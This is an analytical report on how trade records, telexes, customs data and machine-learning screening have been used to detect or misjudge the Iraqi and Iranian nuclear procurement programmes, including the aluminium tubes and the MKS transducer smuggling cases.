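Trade records played no part in the discovery of Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment programme. Early in the Gulf War, an American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building at Tarmiya, a suspected centrifuge or missile site. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out, and large air raids followed. In May 1991 the first inspectors found that the building's power supply was far too large for either purpose and that the site had its own 175-megawatt substation. During their visit, a defector left Iraq and said he had worked as an electrical engineer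 on a huge electromagnetic project. On 28 June another inspection team photographed about 100 trucks leaving a military compound with the project's equipment, while Iraqi security men shot at the inspectors. Iraq then declared its enrichment programmes.

### Checking declarations against paper

Trade records became much more useful once inspectors had a declaration to compare them with. The foundry gave the IAEA its drawing of the iron castings, and inspectors obtained the drawing that Iraqi workshops had used to finish them. Using both drawings and a magnet they found near Tarmiya, inspectors could connect an innocent-looking commercial order to a particular part of a separator.

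The largest collection of papers came from two dawn inspections in Baghdad in September 1991. Inspectors found bomb design calculations on the first day and the programme's procurement and personnel records on the second. Iraqi forces kept them in a car park for four days to stop them leaving with the files, and some inspectors read documents to headquarters over the telephone. About 70,000 pages reached Vienna, where analysts used them to reconstruct how the programme bought its goods and to judge which suppliers had known what the goods were for.

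Inspectors also compared what Iraq had imported with what it handed over. The centrifuges it surrendered looked too primitive for the materials it admitted buying, and in 1992 Davis and Kay feared that there was a hidden centrifuge plant. Iraq was indeed hiding things. It had told the IAEA that the centrifuge work took place at Tuwaitha, its declared research centre, when the real site was at Rashidiya, on the edge of Baghdad. It had also hidden documents, components and spools of carbon fibre, which inspectors obtained only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Husayn Kamil, who had run the programme, defected in August 1995. But the mismatch was poor evidence of what Iraq was hiding, even though it was good evidence of concealment, because the Iraq Survey Group found no sign that a working plant had ever existed.

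### Import monitoring under resolution 1051

The UN wanted a permanent check on what Iraq bought after sanctions ended. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1051 (1996)* approved a system for monitoring future sales to Iraq of goods that could contribute to banned weapons. *Council approves export/import monitoring mechanism*, a UN account of the vote, explains that the IAEA and the UN Special Commission, which handled non-nuclear weapons, would run the system through a joint unit in New York. Exporting governments were to notify the unit of planned sales, and Iraq was to declare its imports. If a factory imported a machine, inspectors in Iraq could then visit to see whether the machine was there and what it was making. One delegate in the Council debate expected the system to benefit Iraq as well, by encouraging companies to trade with it.

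This was a much stronger check than a mirror gap in ordinary customs statistics, because it compared two declarations of the same item and added an inspection. But a smuggled machine would appear in neither declaration, so only the inspections could expose it, and the inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. Iraq did not hand over its half-yearly declarations for the period from mid-1998 until October 2002, according to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003).

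From May 2002 the IAEA also reviewed contracts that exporters submitted for UN approval. By the end of March 2003 it had assessed 9,965 submissions and found banned items in nine of them. The low count is reassuring about trade that went through the UN, but Iraq was also buying through front companies. So when inspectors returned in November 2002, they took customs investigators and computer specialists to Iraqi trading companies and factory purchasing departments. They copied about 4,000 pages and 100 gigabytes of data.

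### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminium alloy. Iraq eventually sought more than 100,000, according to *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003). In June 2001, authorities in the Middle East seized a shipment of about 2,000. According to a book passage reproduced by National Review, the Iraqi agent tried to recover the tubes by claiming they were for race-car parts in Lebanon. Tubes of this alloy wider than 75 millimetres are on the nuclear control lists because they can be made into centrifuge rotors, and UN resolutions barred Iraq from importing them for any purpose.

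In April 2001 the CIA advised senior officials that the tubes had little use outside uranium enrichment. Its analysts came to believe that the dimensions matched those of a 1950s centrifuge designed by the engineer Gernot Zippe, and that the alloy, price and precision were all excessive for a rocket. They also took Iraq's use of intermediary countries as a sign of a secret project. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) found this persuasive, as did the army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which assessed conventional weapons. The center's Iraq analyst did not know the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq was copying.

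The Energy Department's intelligence office disagreed the day after the CIA's first assessment. Its analysts thought the tubes were more likely to be for conventional weapons, and within a month they had identified the weapon as the Nasser 81, an 81 mm rocket that Iraq made by copying the Italian Medusa. Iraq had held 160,000 similar tubes in 1989 and 66,737 in 1996.

| Feature | Tubes Iraq wanted | Centrifuge rotor | 81 mm rocket |
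|---|---|---|---|
| Alloy | 7075-T6 | Usable, with about half the performance of the materials Iraq had pursued before 1991 | Same alloy |
| Outer diameter | 81 mm | About 145 mm in Iraq's own pre-1991 machine | 81 mm |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | Under 1 mm in Zippe's designs | 3.3 mm |
| Length | 900 mm | Less than half that in Zippe's designs | 900 mm, cut to 868 mm |
| Variation allowed in outer diameter | 0.1 mm | Roughly 0.01 mm if used as delivered | 0.4 mm in the Italian original |

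Only the tubes' inner diameter was close to that of Zippe's rotors. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* traces the supposed match from the CIA to the DIA, which repeated a figure of 2.8 millimetres for the rotors' wall thickness, about three times the true value. The CIA had a better comparison in the Beams centrifuge, another old design, which Iraq had tried before the war and which was similar to the tubes in length and wall thickness.

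The tight tolerances were the CIA's best argument, since Iraq was asking for more precision than its rocket seemed to need. American rocket engineers later told Senate investigators that the tubes were needlessly precise but usable in a rocket, and that an inexperienced designer might well ask for such precision. The tubes were also not precise enough for a centrifuge rotor. Iraq could have machined them to a rotor's thickness, but then it would have had no reason to specify a flawless inner surface that the machining would remove.

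The price was not unusual either. Iraq typically negotiated $15 or $16 a tube, and an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for something similar.

Laboratory tests of the tubes were less helpful than they first appeared. In January 2003 the CIA reported that one tube had spun successfully at 90,000 revolutions a minute, the operating speed of a Zippe centrifuge. Its corrected report in May listed 31 tests, in which only one sample had reached that speed without visible damage. Three others deformed at slightly higher speeds. All the agencies already agreed that the alloy could in principle be used for a rotor, so the tests could not show what Iraq intended to make.

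Tens of thousands of rotors would also need end caps, bearings and housings, and there was no intelligence that Iraq was trying to buy them in such numbers. In the 1980s, when it was preparing to build centrifuges, it had bought housings, pump parts and motor cores in bulk. The CIA and its allies pointed instead to Iraqi attempts to buy magnet production lines, balancing machines and machine tools. Iraq said the magnets were for missiles and field telephones, and the Iraq Survey Group later found nothing to contradict this.

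The secrecy proved very little about the tubes' purpose, because Iraq could not legally import them for rockets or for centrifuges and had to disguise the buyer in either case. It even used front companies for everyday goods that it was allowed to buy.

In a joint estimate in October 2002, most American intelligence agencies cited the tubes as compelling evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its enrichment programme. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the tubes. The Energy Department still agreed, based on other evidence, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and only the State Department's bureau found the case for that inadequate.

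### What the inspectors found

In Iraq, the IAEA traced the order through the bureaucracy. An engineer on the rocket programme explained that his ministry had demanded a better rocket without major design changes, and that tolerances were the one thing he could improve. Each change needed approval from officials as senior as the minister. Inspectors compared the approvals with the purchase requests and found that whenever the specification changed, a corresponding request went out to suppliers. They also tested tubes left over from the 1980s and confirmed that they were made of the same alloy as the new ones. The Washington Post (2003) reported that the new tubes were inscribed with the word "rocket". A smuggler could easily have added that, but the approval papers were much harder to invent after the fact.

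On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that an extensive investigation had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything except copying rockets. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The Senate Intelligence Committee agreed with him in 2004. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Panel Blasts Pre-War Intelligence* quotes the committee's conclusion that the information American agencies already had about the tubes indicated that they were for rockets.

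The mistake about the tubes therefore differed from the claim that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger, whose supporting documents the IAEA found to be forged. The tube shipment was real, the item was controlled, the buyer was Iraq, and American agencies had samples to measure. Even a confirmed delivery would not have shown what the tubes were for, because the same military-industrial organisation ran the rocket factories and had run the centrifuge programme. A real shipment of a controlled item can still lead to a false conclusion about its use. Analysts can test that conclusion by looking for evidence that would differ between the two uses, such as the missing bearings or the older stock of identical tubes.

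The Iraq Survey Group judged in 2004 that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes, but acknowledged that parts of the story remained odd. In January 2003 the Iraqi army approved a rocket with looser tolerances, made from tubes that Iraq had produced itself, yet officials were still trying to buy the more precise ones through a Syrian company. The investigators blamed bureaucratic momentum and fear of the minister in charge. They could not corroborate a report that Iraq had also asked about 84 mm tubes, which would not have fitted the rocket launcher. They did find a document showing that Iraq already had 500 tons of solid 7075 aluminium shafts, 120 mm in diameter, and was using some of them for rockets. If Iraq had wanted aluminium rotors, it could have made larger tubes from those shafts without importing any.

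## What did Iran's dual-use purchases reveal?

In the early 1990s, Iran's purchases led Western governments to suspect a secret enrichment programme, about ten years before the plant at Natanz became public. Most of the goods also had civilian uses, and Iran later gave innocent explanations for several of the orders that had worried analysts most. While Iran was under sanctions, investigators sometimes traced a purchase to its centrifuge organisation but could not tell which of the organisation's plants had received the goods.

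### The university's telexes

In 1989 Iran founded the Physics Research Center at Lavisan-Shian, in north Tehran. Its declared purpose was to prepare for nuclear attacks and accidents, according to Iran Watch's *Physics Research Center (PHRC)*. Soon afterwards, Western intelligence agencies began to intercept telexes (typed messages sent between teleprinters) from Sharif University of Technology to foreign suppliers. Some of the university's requests carried the centre's telex number, and the centre was known to have contracts with the Iranian military. Analysts concluded that the military was buying enrichment equipment in the university's name.

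ISIS later obtained about 1,600 telexes, most from 1990 to 1993. *The Physics Research Center Telexes* (Albright and Brannan) describes attempts to buy goods for centrifuges, heavy water production and uranium conversion, which includes making the gas that centrifuges enrich. The IAEA asked Iran about some of these orders, and Iran answered in 2007 and 2008. *Misread Telexes Led Analysts to See Iran Nuclear Arms Programme* (Porter, 2014) gives Iran's answers on four of them.

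| Order | Why it looked suspicious | Iran's explanation | Evidence Iran gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-vacuum equipment | Centrifuges run in a vacuum | Student experiments with thin coatings | Experiment manuals, internal letters, shipping papers |
| Ring magnets | Centrifuge bearings use them | Student experiments on magnets and electric currents | Manuals, funding requests, an invoice |
| Balancing machine | It could balance the rotor parts of a P1 centrifuge | Work in the mechanical engineering department | Similar papers; inspectors also found the machine there |
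| 45 cylinders of fluorine | Fluorine and uranium make uranium hexafluoride | Research on the chemical stability of plastic containers | The request and letters to the university's president |

The evidence is strongest for the balancing machine, because inspectors found it where Iran said it was. Iran's only evidence about the fluorine was correspondence.

Porter concludes that American agencies based a decade of assessments on a mistake. He points out that in February 2008 the IAEA declared its questions about the orders "no longer outstanding at this stage". But the IAEA still wanted to better understand the research centre's role in the nuclear programme.

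Albright and Brannan had reached the opposite conclusion by following the payments. Orders began with the university's purchasing department, but when the bills were due, the telexes listed the centre and its head, Sayyed Abbas Shahmoradi-Zavareh, as responsible. When a European supplier could not get its money from the Frankfurt branch of an Iranian bank, the branch sent its questions to the centre. After press reports in 1993 accused the university of buying for a secret centrifuge programme, its name appeared less often in the centre's orders.

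Porter offers an innocent explanation for some of this. Shahmoradi was a professor at Sharif, and several departments had asked him to help them buy equipment, so his telex number could have ended up on their orders and bills. But that wouldn't explain orders in the name of an oil company. On 5 April 1991, a German supplier quoted a price for several thousand kilograms of ceramic balls, which give chemicals more surface to react on. Both the oil industry and uranium conversion plants use them. Albright and Brannan report in *Telexes* that the quotation went to the university's telex number and named Kala Naft, an Iranian company that buys for the oil industry, as the receiver. Eleven days later, the supplier wrote to the centre's own number about an order whose code ISIS links to the centre's uranium conversion department. Kala Naft may have known nothing about it.

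One supplier received a request for prices in the university's name that indicated the goods were for nuclear research and uranium enrichment, so it did not need to work out any codes. It refused to quote for fear of breaking export law. It had also received other enquiries from the university and the centre, at least one of them with an order number that ISIS associates with centrifuges.

Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of the university and later Iran's foreign minister, signed a letter in 1991 assuring a European supplier that its goods were for teaching and research. ISIS thinks he probably knew about the deception. A spokesman for Iran's UN mission denied that Salehi had been involved in anything illicit, Israel Hayom reported.

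In 2004 investigators linked American-made whole body counters, which measure radioactive material inside a person, to the centre's headquarters. The buyer had falsely told the supplier that they were for the university. But whole body counters would also suit an institute that prepared for nuclear casualties, so this discovery does little to show that the centre was enriching uranium.

Both accounts are probably right about part of the trade. Iran's papers explain four orders, and the collection covers many more. Albright, Brannan and Stricker (2012), in *The Physics Research Center and Iran's Parallel Military Nuclear Program*, accept that some goods could have gone to the university, although they think most were for the centre or its sponsors. They also acknowledge that the telexes do not show an extensive effort to develop a weapon itself. The evidence that the centre used front companies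 is fairly strong, but the evidence that it ever got a centrifuge programme working is much weaker, because an enquiry about goods does not show that they were delivered.

### 100,000 ring magnets

Another attempt to buy ring magnets caused a similar argument twenty years later. In February 2013 ISIS published an enquiry that an Iranian trading company, Jahan Tech Rooyan Pars, had placed on a Chinese website in late 2011. The company wanted 100,000 magnets, enough for 50,000 centrifuges, which was more than five times as many as Iran had, according to Physics Today's *Iran attempted large-scale purchase of banned centrifuge magnets* (2013). Nobody knew whether the company had obtained any. ISIS inferred that Iran meant to expand its enrichment programme greatly.

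ISIS had hidden the magnets' dimensions to avoid spreading sensitive information, so outsiders could not check whether they fitted a centrifuge. But it had left their strength visible, and Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis (2013), in *Ring Magnets*, used that to test the claim. The company had asked for a strength of 3 megagauss-oersteds, a measure of the magnetic energy that a material can store. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's controls start at 10, but a magnet well below that threshold can work in an early centrifuge. The magnets that Pakistan tried to buy in Germany in 1991 for its P2 centrifuges had a strength of a little over 2. The low strength is therefore weak evidence for some commentators' view that the company's magnets were not for centrifuges.

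This only shows that the magnets could have been for centrifuges. In comments carried by Common Dreams (2013), Yousaf Butt, who worked at the same research centre as Lewis, pointed out that such magnets have many other uses, including in loudspeakers, motors and MRI scanners. The buyer's identity is a better reason for suspicion. Canada had sanctioned the company in 2012 for supporting sensitive nuclear activities, but did not publish what the company had allegedly done.

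When Iran signed the nuclear deal in 2015, it had about 19,000 centrifuges, far fewer than the 50,000 suggested by the quantity of magnets. The purchase may have failed, or the magnets may have been for something else. A buyer can also ask about a large quantity just to get a better price.

### Pressure transducers through Shanghai

The evidence is much better for a purchase of pressure transducers, because American investigators obtained the smugglers' messages. *Illicit Trade Networks* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs the deal from them. In February 2009 Eyvaz Technic, a Tehran company that supplied the centrifuge programme, asked an Iranian trader called Jamili for 790 transducers, which it could no longer buy directly in England. Jamili turned to Sihai Cheng, a trader in Shanghai. The enquiry described a highly corrosive gas and mentioned hydrofluoric acid, which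 forms when uranium hexafluoride meets moisture, but it did not name uranium hexafluoride itself.

Cheng approached the Shanghai office of MKS Instruments, a Massachusetts manufacturer, and said his customer was in Singapore. The staff refused to deal with him when he would not name the customer. Cheng then got the name of the office's local agent, Wang Ping, through a friend at an electronics factory. Wang was afraid MKS would trace the instruments to him through their serial numbers and the payments, so he and Cheng agreed to remove the numbers, send the money to a company owned by Wang's relative, and ship from Hong Kong instead of Shanghai.

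Wang already had partners inside MKS. Qiang Hu, the sales manager in Shanghai, and several colleagues had been selling transducers illegally since 2007. They kept accurate books for themselves and showed false ones to auditors from headquarters. Sometimes they ordered extra instruments under genuine customers' export licences, and sometimes they named one of Wang's front companies as the end user and said it made medical cleaning systems. American officials had therefore licensed the exports, and the shipping papers from Massachusetts would have matched the licences.

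Between 2009 and 2011, Cheng supplied 1,185 transducers to Iran and received more than $1.8 million for them. He sent them from Hong Kong to Tehran by courier. The missing serial numbers worried the Iranian buyers, who suspected that the instruments were not American.

Albright and colleagues identify an unusual rise in shipments to MKS Shanghai as one of the few warning signs available to American officials, but a successful sales team would have produced the same rise. Cheng also paid an unusually high price, initially nearly $1,800 for each instrument, while legitimate customers paid about $1,000 to $1,200. But most of that markup came after the goods had left the United States, so it would not have appeared in American export figures.

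The end user is unusually clear in this case. The messages occasionally named Kalaye Electric, the company that built Iran's centrifuge plants. Photographs that Iran published of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad touring Natanz in 2008 also show MKS transducers on the centrifuge equipment. The photographs predate Cheng's first delivery, so Iran must have had another source before him.

Hu was arrested in May 2012 on a visit to Massachusetts, and British authorities arrested Cheng in February 2014 when he came to watch a football match. By then the transducers had been in Iran for years. Cheng received a nine-year sentence (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, *Extradited Chinese National Sentenced to Nine Years for Providing U.S. Goods*). Hu's group had sold thousands of transducers, and most of the buyers have never been publicly identified.

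### From transducers to centrifuges

Albright and colleagues also estimated how much of Iran's demand the 1,185 transducers could have met. Iran's centrifuges work in cascades, which are groups of machines connected by pipes so that each stage enriches the gas a little further. They assumed 15 stages per cascade, one transducer per stage and five more elsewhere in the cascade:

$$\text{transducers needed} = \text{cascades} \times (15 + 5)$$

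Iran had installed 58 production cascades by early 2012, which would need 1,160 transducers. A year later it had 89, which would need 1,780. Cheng's deliveries were therefore large enough to matter a great deal.

Comparing transducer deliveries with the number each cascade needs is a good way to test whether a purchase is large enough to be important, but not a reliable way to count centrifuges. An analyst who knew only about the deliveries could divide 1,185 transducers by 20 per cascade and estimate that Iran had about 59 cascades, which is almost exactly the right number for early 2012. That agreement is partly luck. If each cascade needed only ten transducers, the same deliveries would be enough for 118 cascades. Some of the transducers may also have replaced worn-out ones, and nobody outside Iran knows how many it had bought before 2009.

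### What governments told the UN

From 2010 to 2016, a UN Panel of Experts investigated breaches of the sanctions on Iran. One of its cases, summarised by the Wisconsin Project, began in 2011, when a Finnish manufacturer agreed to sell a frequency converter to an engineering company in Pakistan. Some frequency converters, like the inverters Pakistan bought from Emerson, can power centrifuges. Without telling the manufacturer, the Pakistani freight forwarder then asked for the receiver on the air waybill to be changed to Farayand, a company in Tehran. Dubai customs impounded the shipment because the documents were inconsistent. Shipping documents rarely reveal a diversion, and they did here only because the forwarder put the Iranian company's name on one of them.

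In another case, in 2012 and 2013, a German citizen of Iranian background obtained vacuum pumps, butterfly valves and other goods that were not on the control lists. The goods were for solid-fuel missiles, but an analyst who had seen only the pumps could have concluded that they were for enrichment.

The United Nations' *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2014) describes a "drastic" fall in the number of suspected purchases that governments brought to the panel. Iran may have been buying less, but governments also had a reason to report fewer of the cases they knew about, because they were negotiating with Iran. The report came out less than two months before the deadline for a comprehensive agreement.

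### Finding Natanz and Fordow

The telexes would probably not have led anyone to Natanz, even if ISIS read them correctly. Albright and colleagues wrote in 2012 that the Physics Research Center's centrifuge work appeared to be independent of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, which built Natanz. Around 2001, the organization ordered the rotating parts for 10,000 centrifuges from a military contractor inside Iran, and a domestic order creates no customs record. The organization's original centrifuge technology had come from the Khan network.

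Albright (2007), in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, told a congressional committee that an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear activities in Iran in mid-2002. ISIS published satellite images of Natanz that December, and IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003. The announcement and the images made the site public, though procurement information could have contributed, since the opposition group did not have to disclose how it knew.

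As in Iraq, purchasing records became more useful once inspectors had the government's own account to check against them. Iran said that its Atomic Energy Organization had carried out one early phase of centrifuge research without help from universities or the Physics Research Center. In November 2007 the IAEA reported that this was "not inconsistent" with its findings, which came from interviews, Iranian documents and procurement information. This cautious wording meant that the inspectors had found no contradiction. They still wanted to examine the role of a university where they had found uranium particles.

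In September 2009, the United States, Britain and France publicly revealed Fordow, an underground plant near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about it a few days earlier. American officials said they had been watching the site for several years. The three governments have not published all their evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether Iran's purchases helped expose the plant.

The transducer case suggests why it would have been hard to detect Fordow from purchases alone. Cheng sent his first four shipments in 2009, while Iran was building Fordow in secret. Natanz was public by then and used the same instruments, and Kalaye Electric bought for both plants. Fordow was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, which would need around 360 transducers by Albright and colleagues' estimate. An investigator who had traced every shipment to Kalaye Electric could still reasonably have assumed that all the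 transducers were for Natanz.

### Purchases declared in advance

The 2015 nuclear deal, which took effect in January 2016, included a procurement channel meant to make Iran's lawful purchases easier to check. A government whose company wanted to sell Iran a listed nuclear or dual-use item first sent the UN Security Council a proposal that described the goods and their intended use and named the end user. A working group of the countries in the deal, including Iran, reviewed the proposal and recommended whether the Council should approve it. Iran had to let the exporting government verify how the buyer used dual-use goods. For equipment made specifically for nuclear work, Iran had to give the IAEA access to the place of use.

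This removed one of the hardest problems in the earlier cases. If inspectors found a newly imported, listed transducer in Iran without approval, they did not have to prove it was for a centrifuge, because the import itself broke the rules. But they still had to find it, and the channel helped less with goods below the control thresholds, such as the ring magnets, which needed approval only if the exporting government thought they might contribute to a forbidden activity.

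Governments submitted only a few dozen proposals in the channel's first years, but that number is weak evidence about how much Iran was buying. Iran may have had little need for listed goods, or it may have been getting them in other ways. Many companies also avoided Iran altogether, especially after the United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. The Panel of Experts, which might have investigated purchases outside the channel, had closed when the deal took effect.

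Britain, France and Germany started the process of restoring UN sanctions in August 2025, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. The European Union put the Isfahan Nuclear Technology Center back on its own sanctions list on 29 September, according to Iran Watch's *Esfahan (Isfahan) Nuclear Technology Center*. The procurement channel lost its purpose because the restored UN resolutions prohibit most of the sales it was set up to approve.

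The same resolutions provide for a sanctions committee and a new Panel of Experts. Russia and China rejected the return of the sanctions as unlawful. Because the committee works by consensus, either country can obstruct the appointment of a panel. Without a panel, no UN body has the job of collecting cases like the Finnish frequency converter, and outsiders rely on court records, announced seizures and whatever governments decide to publish.

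## How well can analysts find a hidden nuclear programme in customs data?

Customs data have helped analysts identify previously unknown buyers for nuclear programmes that governments already knew about. Analysts have not yet shown that the data can reveal a programme nobody suspects, because the main published tests all began with known buyers or known nuclear sites. Even those tests produced only leads that someone still had to check.

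### The IAEA's trade analysts

Matti Tarvainen wrote in the IAEA Bulletin in 2009 that the agency had picked up faint signs of undeclared nuclear work in Libya before 2003 but did not know whether they mattered. Its inspection system dated from the late 1960s and concentrated on declared facilities, so it was badly suited to finding a supply network with workshops in several countries. In November 2004 the agency founded a Nuclear Trade and Technology Analysis Unit, which Tarvainen later headed, to bring together everything it knew about procurement networks.

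The IAEA has safeguards agreements with 191 states, which let it verify that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* follows Malin Ardhammar, who often starts by asking whether a country has traded anything relevant to those agreements. Ardhammar compares the state's declarations with national trade statistics, the UN's Comtrade database, industry websites and the IAEA's own records of technical cooperation. The quantities, dates, places, and names and addresses of suppliers and recipients should all agree.

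Suppose a state declares exports of 10 tonnes of natural uranium in a year, but its customers report importing 14. An analyst would first have to rule out the usual innocent causes of such a gap. Unlike a private researcher, the IAEA can then ask the state to explain any remaining gap and send inspectors within the limits of the state's safeguards agreement.

Comparing customs figures with states' declarations works best for uranium, because states have to declare it. Analysts look at carbon fibre, mass spectrometers and pressure transducers case by case. States usually don't have to declare imports of these, so there may be nothing to compare the customs figures with.

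Suppliers can fill part of that gap. Since 2006 the IAEA has asked governments to share, in confidence, details of exports they have denied and purchase enquiries their companies did not fill. The programme is based on the assumption that a secret nuclear project has to buy on the open market, and it depends on voluntary reports. By the end of 2007 the agency had approached about 20 states, and several were contributing. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell one another about refusals so that a buyer turned down in one country cannot simply try the next, but in 2009 the IAEA did not regularly receive those notices. Britain knew about Emerson's inverters for nearly two years before it controlled them, and a voluntary programme would not have obliged it to tell anyone.

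### What else travels under the transducer's code

Controlled pressure transducers share HS code 9026.20 with ordinary instruments such as tyre gauges, gas-cylinder dials and the sensors on factory compressed-air lines. The European Union's control list (item 2B230) defines the controlled type partly by its accuracy and the material of its sensing element. EU customs divide the code into electronic instruments, gauges with a spiral tube or metal diaphragm, and other non-electronic instruments, but not by accuracy.

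The European Commission keeps a correlation table that links each item on the EU control list to the customs codes exporters are likely to use. At the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Versino and colleagues built software called The Big Table to connect it with other control lists and technical handbooks. An analyst can start from an item on another list and find its customs code without knowing the EU list. For example, pressure transducers are item 3.A.7 on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, which corresponds to the EU's 2B230, which is linked to customs code 9026.20. Analysts can also attach notes to a link, such as a reminder to look for prices of around $1,000. The IAEA's trade unit adopted the software.

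Chaining saves time, but it cannot add detail that the codes lack. In *Rating Correlations Between Customs Codes and Export Control Lists*, Chatelus and Heine describe a study that rated the quality of individual links in part of the EU table. They attribute the tables' limitations to differences in purpose and content between customs codes and control lists.

One controlled good can also appear under many customs codes. Nelson illustrates this in *Machine learning for detection of trade in strategic goods* with invented percentages for maraging steel, the rotor material for Khan's P2 centrifuge. The steel leaves the country under nine codes. The most common accounts for 45 per cent of transactions, and one of the least common is for food preparations. Nelson would drop any code with less than a tenth of the transactions, since rare codes may be mistakes. This rule is sensible for studying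 ordinary trade, but it could discard the records of a smuggler who chose a wrong code on purpose.

Customs codes work best for goods that are nuclear by definition. Versino and colleagues' *Nuclear Trade Atlas* gives its highest relevance rating to only five of the 17 commodities: uranium ore, natural uranium, enriched uranium and plutonium, reactors and their parts, and fresh fuel. Nickel powder and tungsten articles rated low. Machinery that separates isotopes has its own code, 8401.20, which rated medium, but a government building a secret enrichment plant would be unlikely to use that code on a customs form.

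Arterburn and colleagues tested screening by product code and found it of little use for identifying new companies of concern. Their alternative was to start with known companies of concern and look for other customers of the same suppliers.

### From listed buyers to unlisted ones

Pakistan was a convenient country for trying this. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and kept importing equipment after Khan's downfall, so its programme was already known. After the tests, the United States put nearly 100 Pakistani organisations, most of them state-owned, on its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that American exporters need a licence to supply. From 2014 the United States also listed private trading companies that bought for these organisations.

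*Trick of the Trade* (Margolin, 2020) describes how the American research group C4ADS worked outward from such lists, using more than four million Pakistani trade records that named the sender and receiver. C4ADS also studied AI chip shipments in 2026.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Take Pakistani buyers on American or Japanese control lists | 55 known entities |
| Find the foreign companies that shipped to them | 955 suppliers |
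| Find the other Pakistani companies those suppliers shipped to | A network of 3,080 entities and 35,872 shipments |
| Keep suppliers that served at least two of the known entities | 33 central suppliers |
| Examine those suppliers' other customers in Pakistan | 46 high-risk entities |

Buying from a central supplier is weak evidence on its own, because a large distributor of laboratory equipment might serve two listed firms and hundreds of innocent ones. The analysts therefore also considered what each company bought, where it was based and who was connected with it. The central suppliers' goods included pressure transmitters, frequency inverters, milling machines and valves, some of which may have been controlled. About a third of these suppliers were in mainland China and almost a fifth in Hong Kong.

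One of the Hong Kong companies, Sunton Tech, had supplied at least seven firms on the American list. At least 60 of its shipments went to an alias of a Pakistani organisation that the United States had listed for buying missile and drone technology. At least ten more went to Innovative Equipment, one of the 46. Innovative Equipment gave the same address as the Civil Works Organization, which a German court in 1993 linked to purchases for Khan's laboratory. The shared address is better evidence than a common supplier, but it doesn't show what Innovative Equipment did with the goods. Sunton Tech also sold to companies connected with the Pakistani army, so analysts cannot use its customer list to separate nuclear purchases from missile or conventional ones.

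There was no public list of firms buying for India's nuclear programme, so C4ADS started instead with the tenders that Indian nuclear sites publish to find contractors. It collected more than 40,000 tender records and found 222 companies that had contracts with one or more of seven unsafeguarded facilities (sites outside IAEA inspection). Of these companies, 86 had worked for at least two of the sites. Seven contractors served the Rare Materials Plant, a centrifuge plant whose highly enriched uranium could fuel naval reactors or weapons.

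The Indian evidence identifies the user more firmly than the Pakistani evidence because the facility itself names its contractor. The group of companies that served several sites received 124,089 imports between January 2017 and July 2019, 92 per cent of them from countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But contractors also have other customers, so some of those goods may have gone to an unsafeguarded plant and some to a cement works. Margolin stresses that the contracts are not necessarily illicit. A programme trying to stay hidden would also not publish tenders, so the Indian method is of little use for finding one.

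C4ADS could rarely tell whether a purchase was illegal, because export licences are not public. Margolin warns that analysts can discard false leads later but cannot recover a buyer they missed at the start. A clandestine programme with no known buyers would probably be much harder to find. In 1975, for example, analysts would have had no list of Khan's front companies to start from.

### Teaching software what normal trade looks like

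The same research group then worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, to test how much of this labour software could do. Arterburn and colleagues tried two kinds of model. The simpler was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts shipments step by step, using features such as the address, the goods or the trading partner. The team trained the forest on shipments by known buyers and treated all others as unknown rather than innocent.

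This model was good at recognising listed companies under misspelt or abbreviated names. It found about 12,000 shipments that an ordinary name search had missed, roughly doubling the total, and saved an estimated 200 hours of analysts' time. But it did not do well at finding new companies.

The team used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record and then tries to reconstruct it, making larger errors on unfamiliar kinds of record. They trained it on all shipments except those by companies with reported links to a weapons programme, then ran it over all the records. A large reconstruction error meant that a shipment was unlike ordinary trade. Analysts then looked for unknown companies whose errors resembled those of the companies with reported links, and drew 50 new leads from 4.3 million records.

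One lead was a company about half an hour from a research laboratory and enrichment plant. It had no traceable website or registration, and it had imported lathes, ball bearings, heat exchangers and measuring instruments. The earlier method would have missed it because it had no recorded trade with any company already linked to a weapons programme. During the project, the US government took action against two of its foreign suppliers, which supports the suspicion but doesn't confirm it.

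By the end of the two-year project, the US government had added to its Entity List at least ten companies that the researchers had identified, six from the Pakistani network study and four from the autoencoder. This was the closest the project came to confirming its leads. A listing means that officials with access to licences and intelligence shared the suspicion. They may have reached it independently, but they could also have worked partly from the same trade records, and a listing is still an administrative decision. The listings show that the methods can find real suspects, but not how often they are wrong, because the researchers do not report how many of the other leads turned out to be innocent.

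The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has worked on the problem for longer. *Automated Detection of Anomalous Shipping Manifests to Identify Illicit Trade* (2013) describes software that groups similar shipping records to help analysts notice shipments that might be part of nuclear smuggling. The groups were coherent, which is a necessary first step but does not measure how many smugglers the software would catch.

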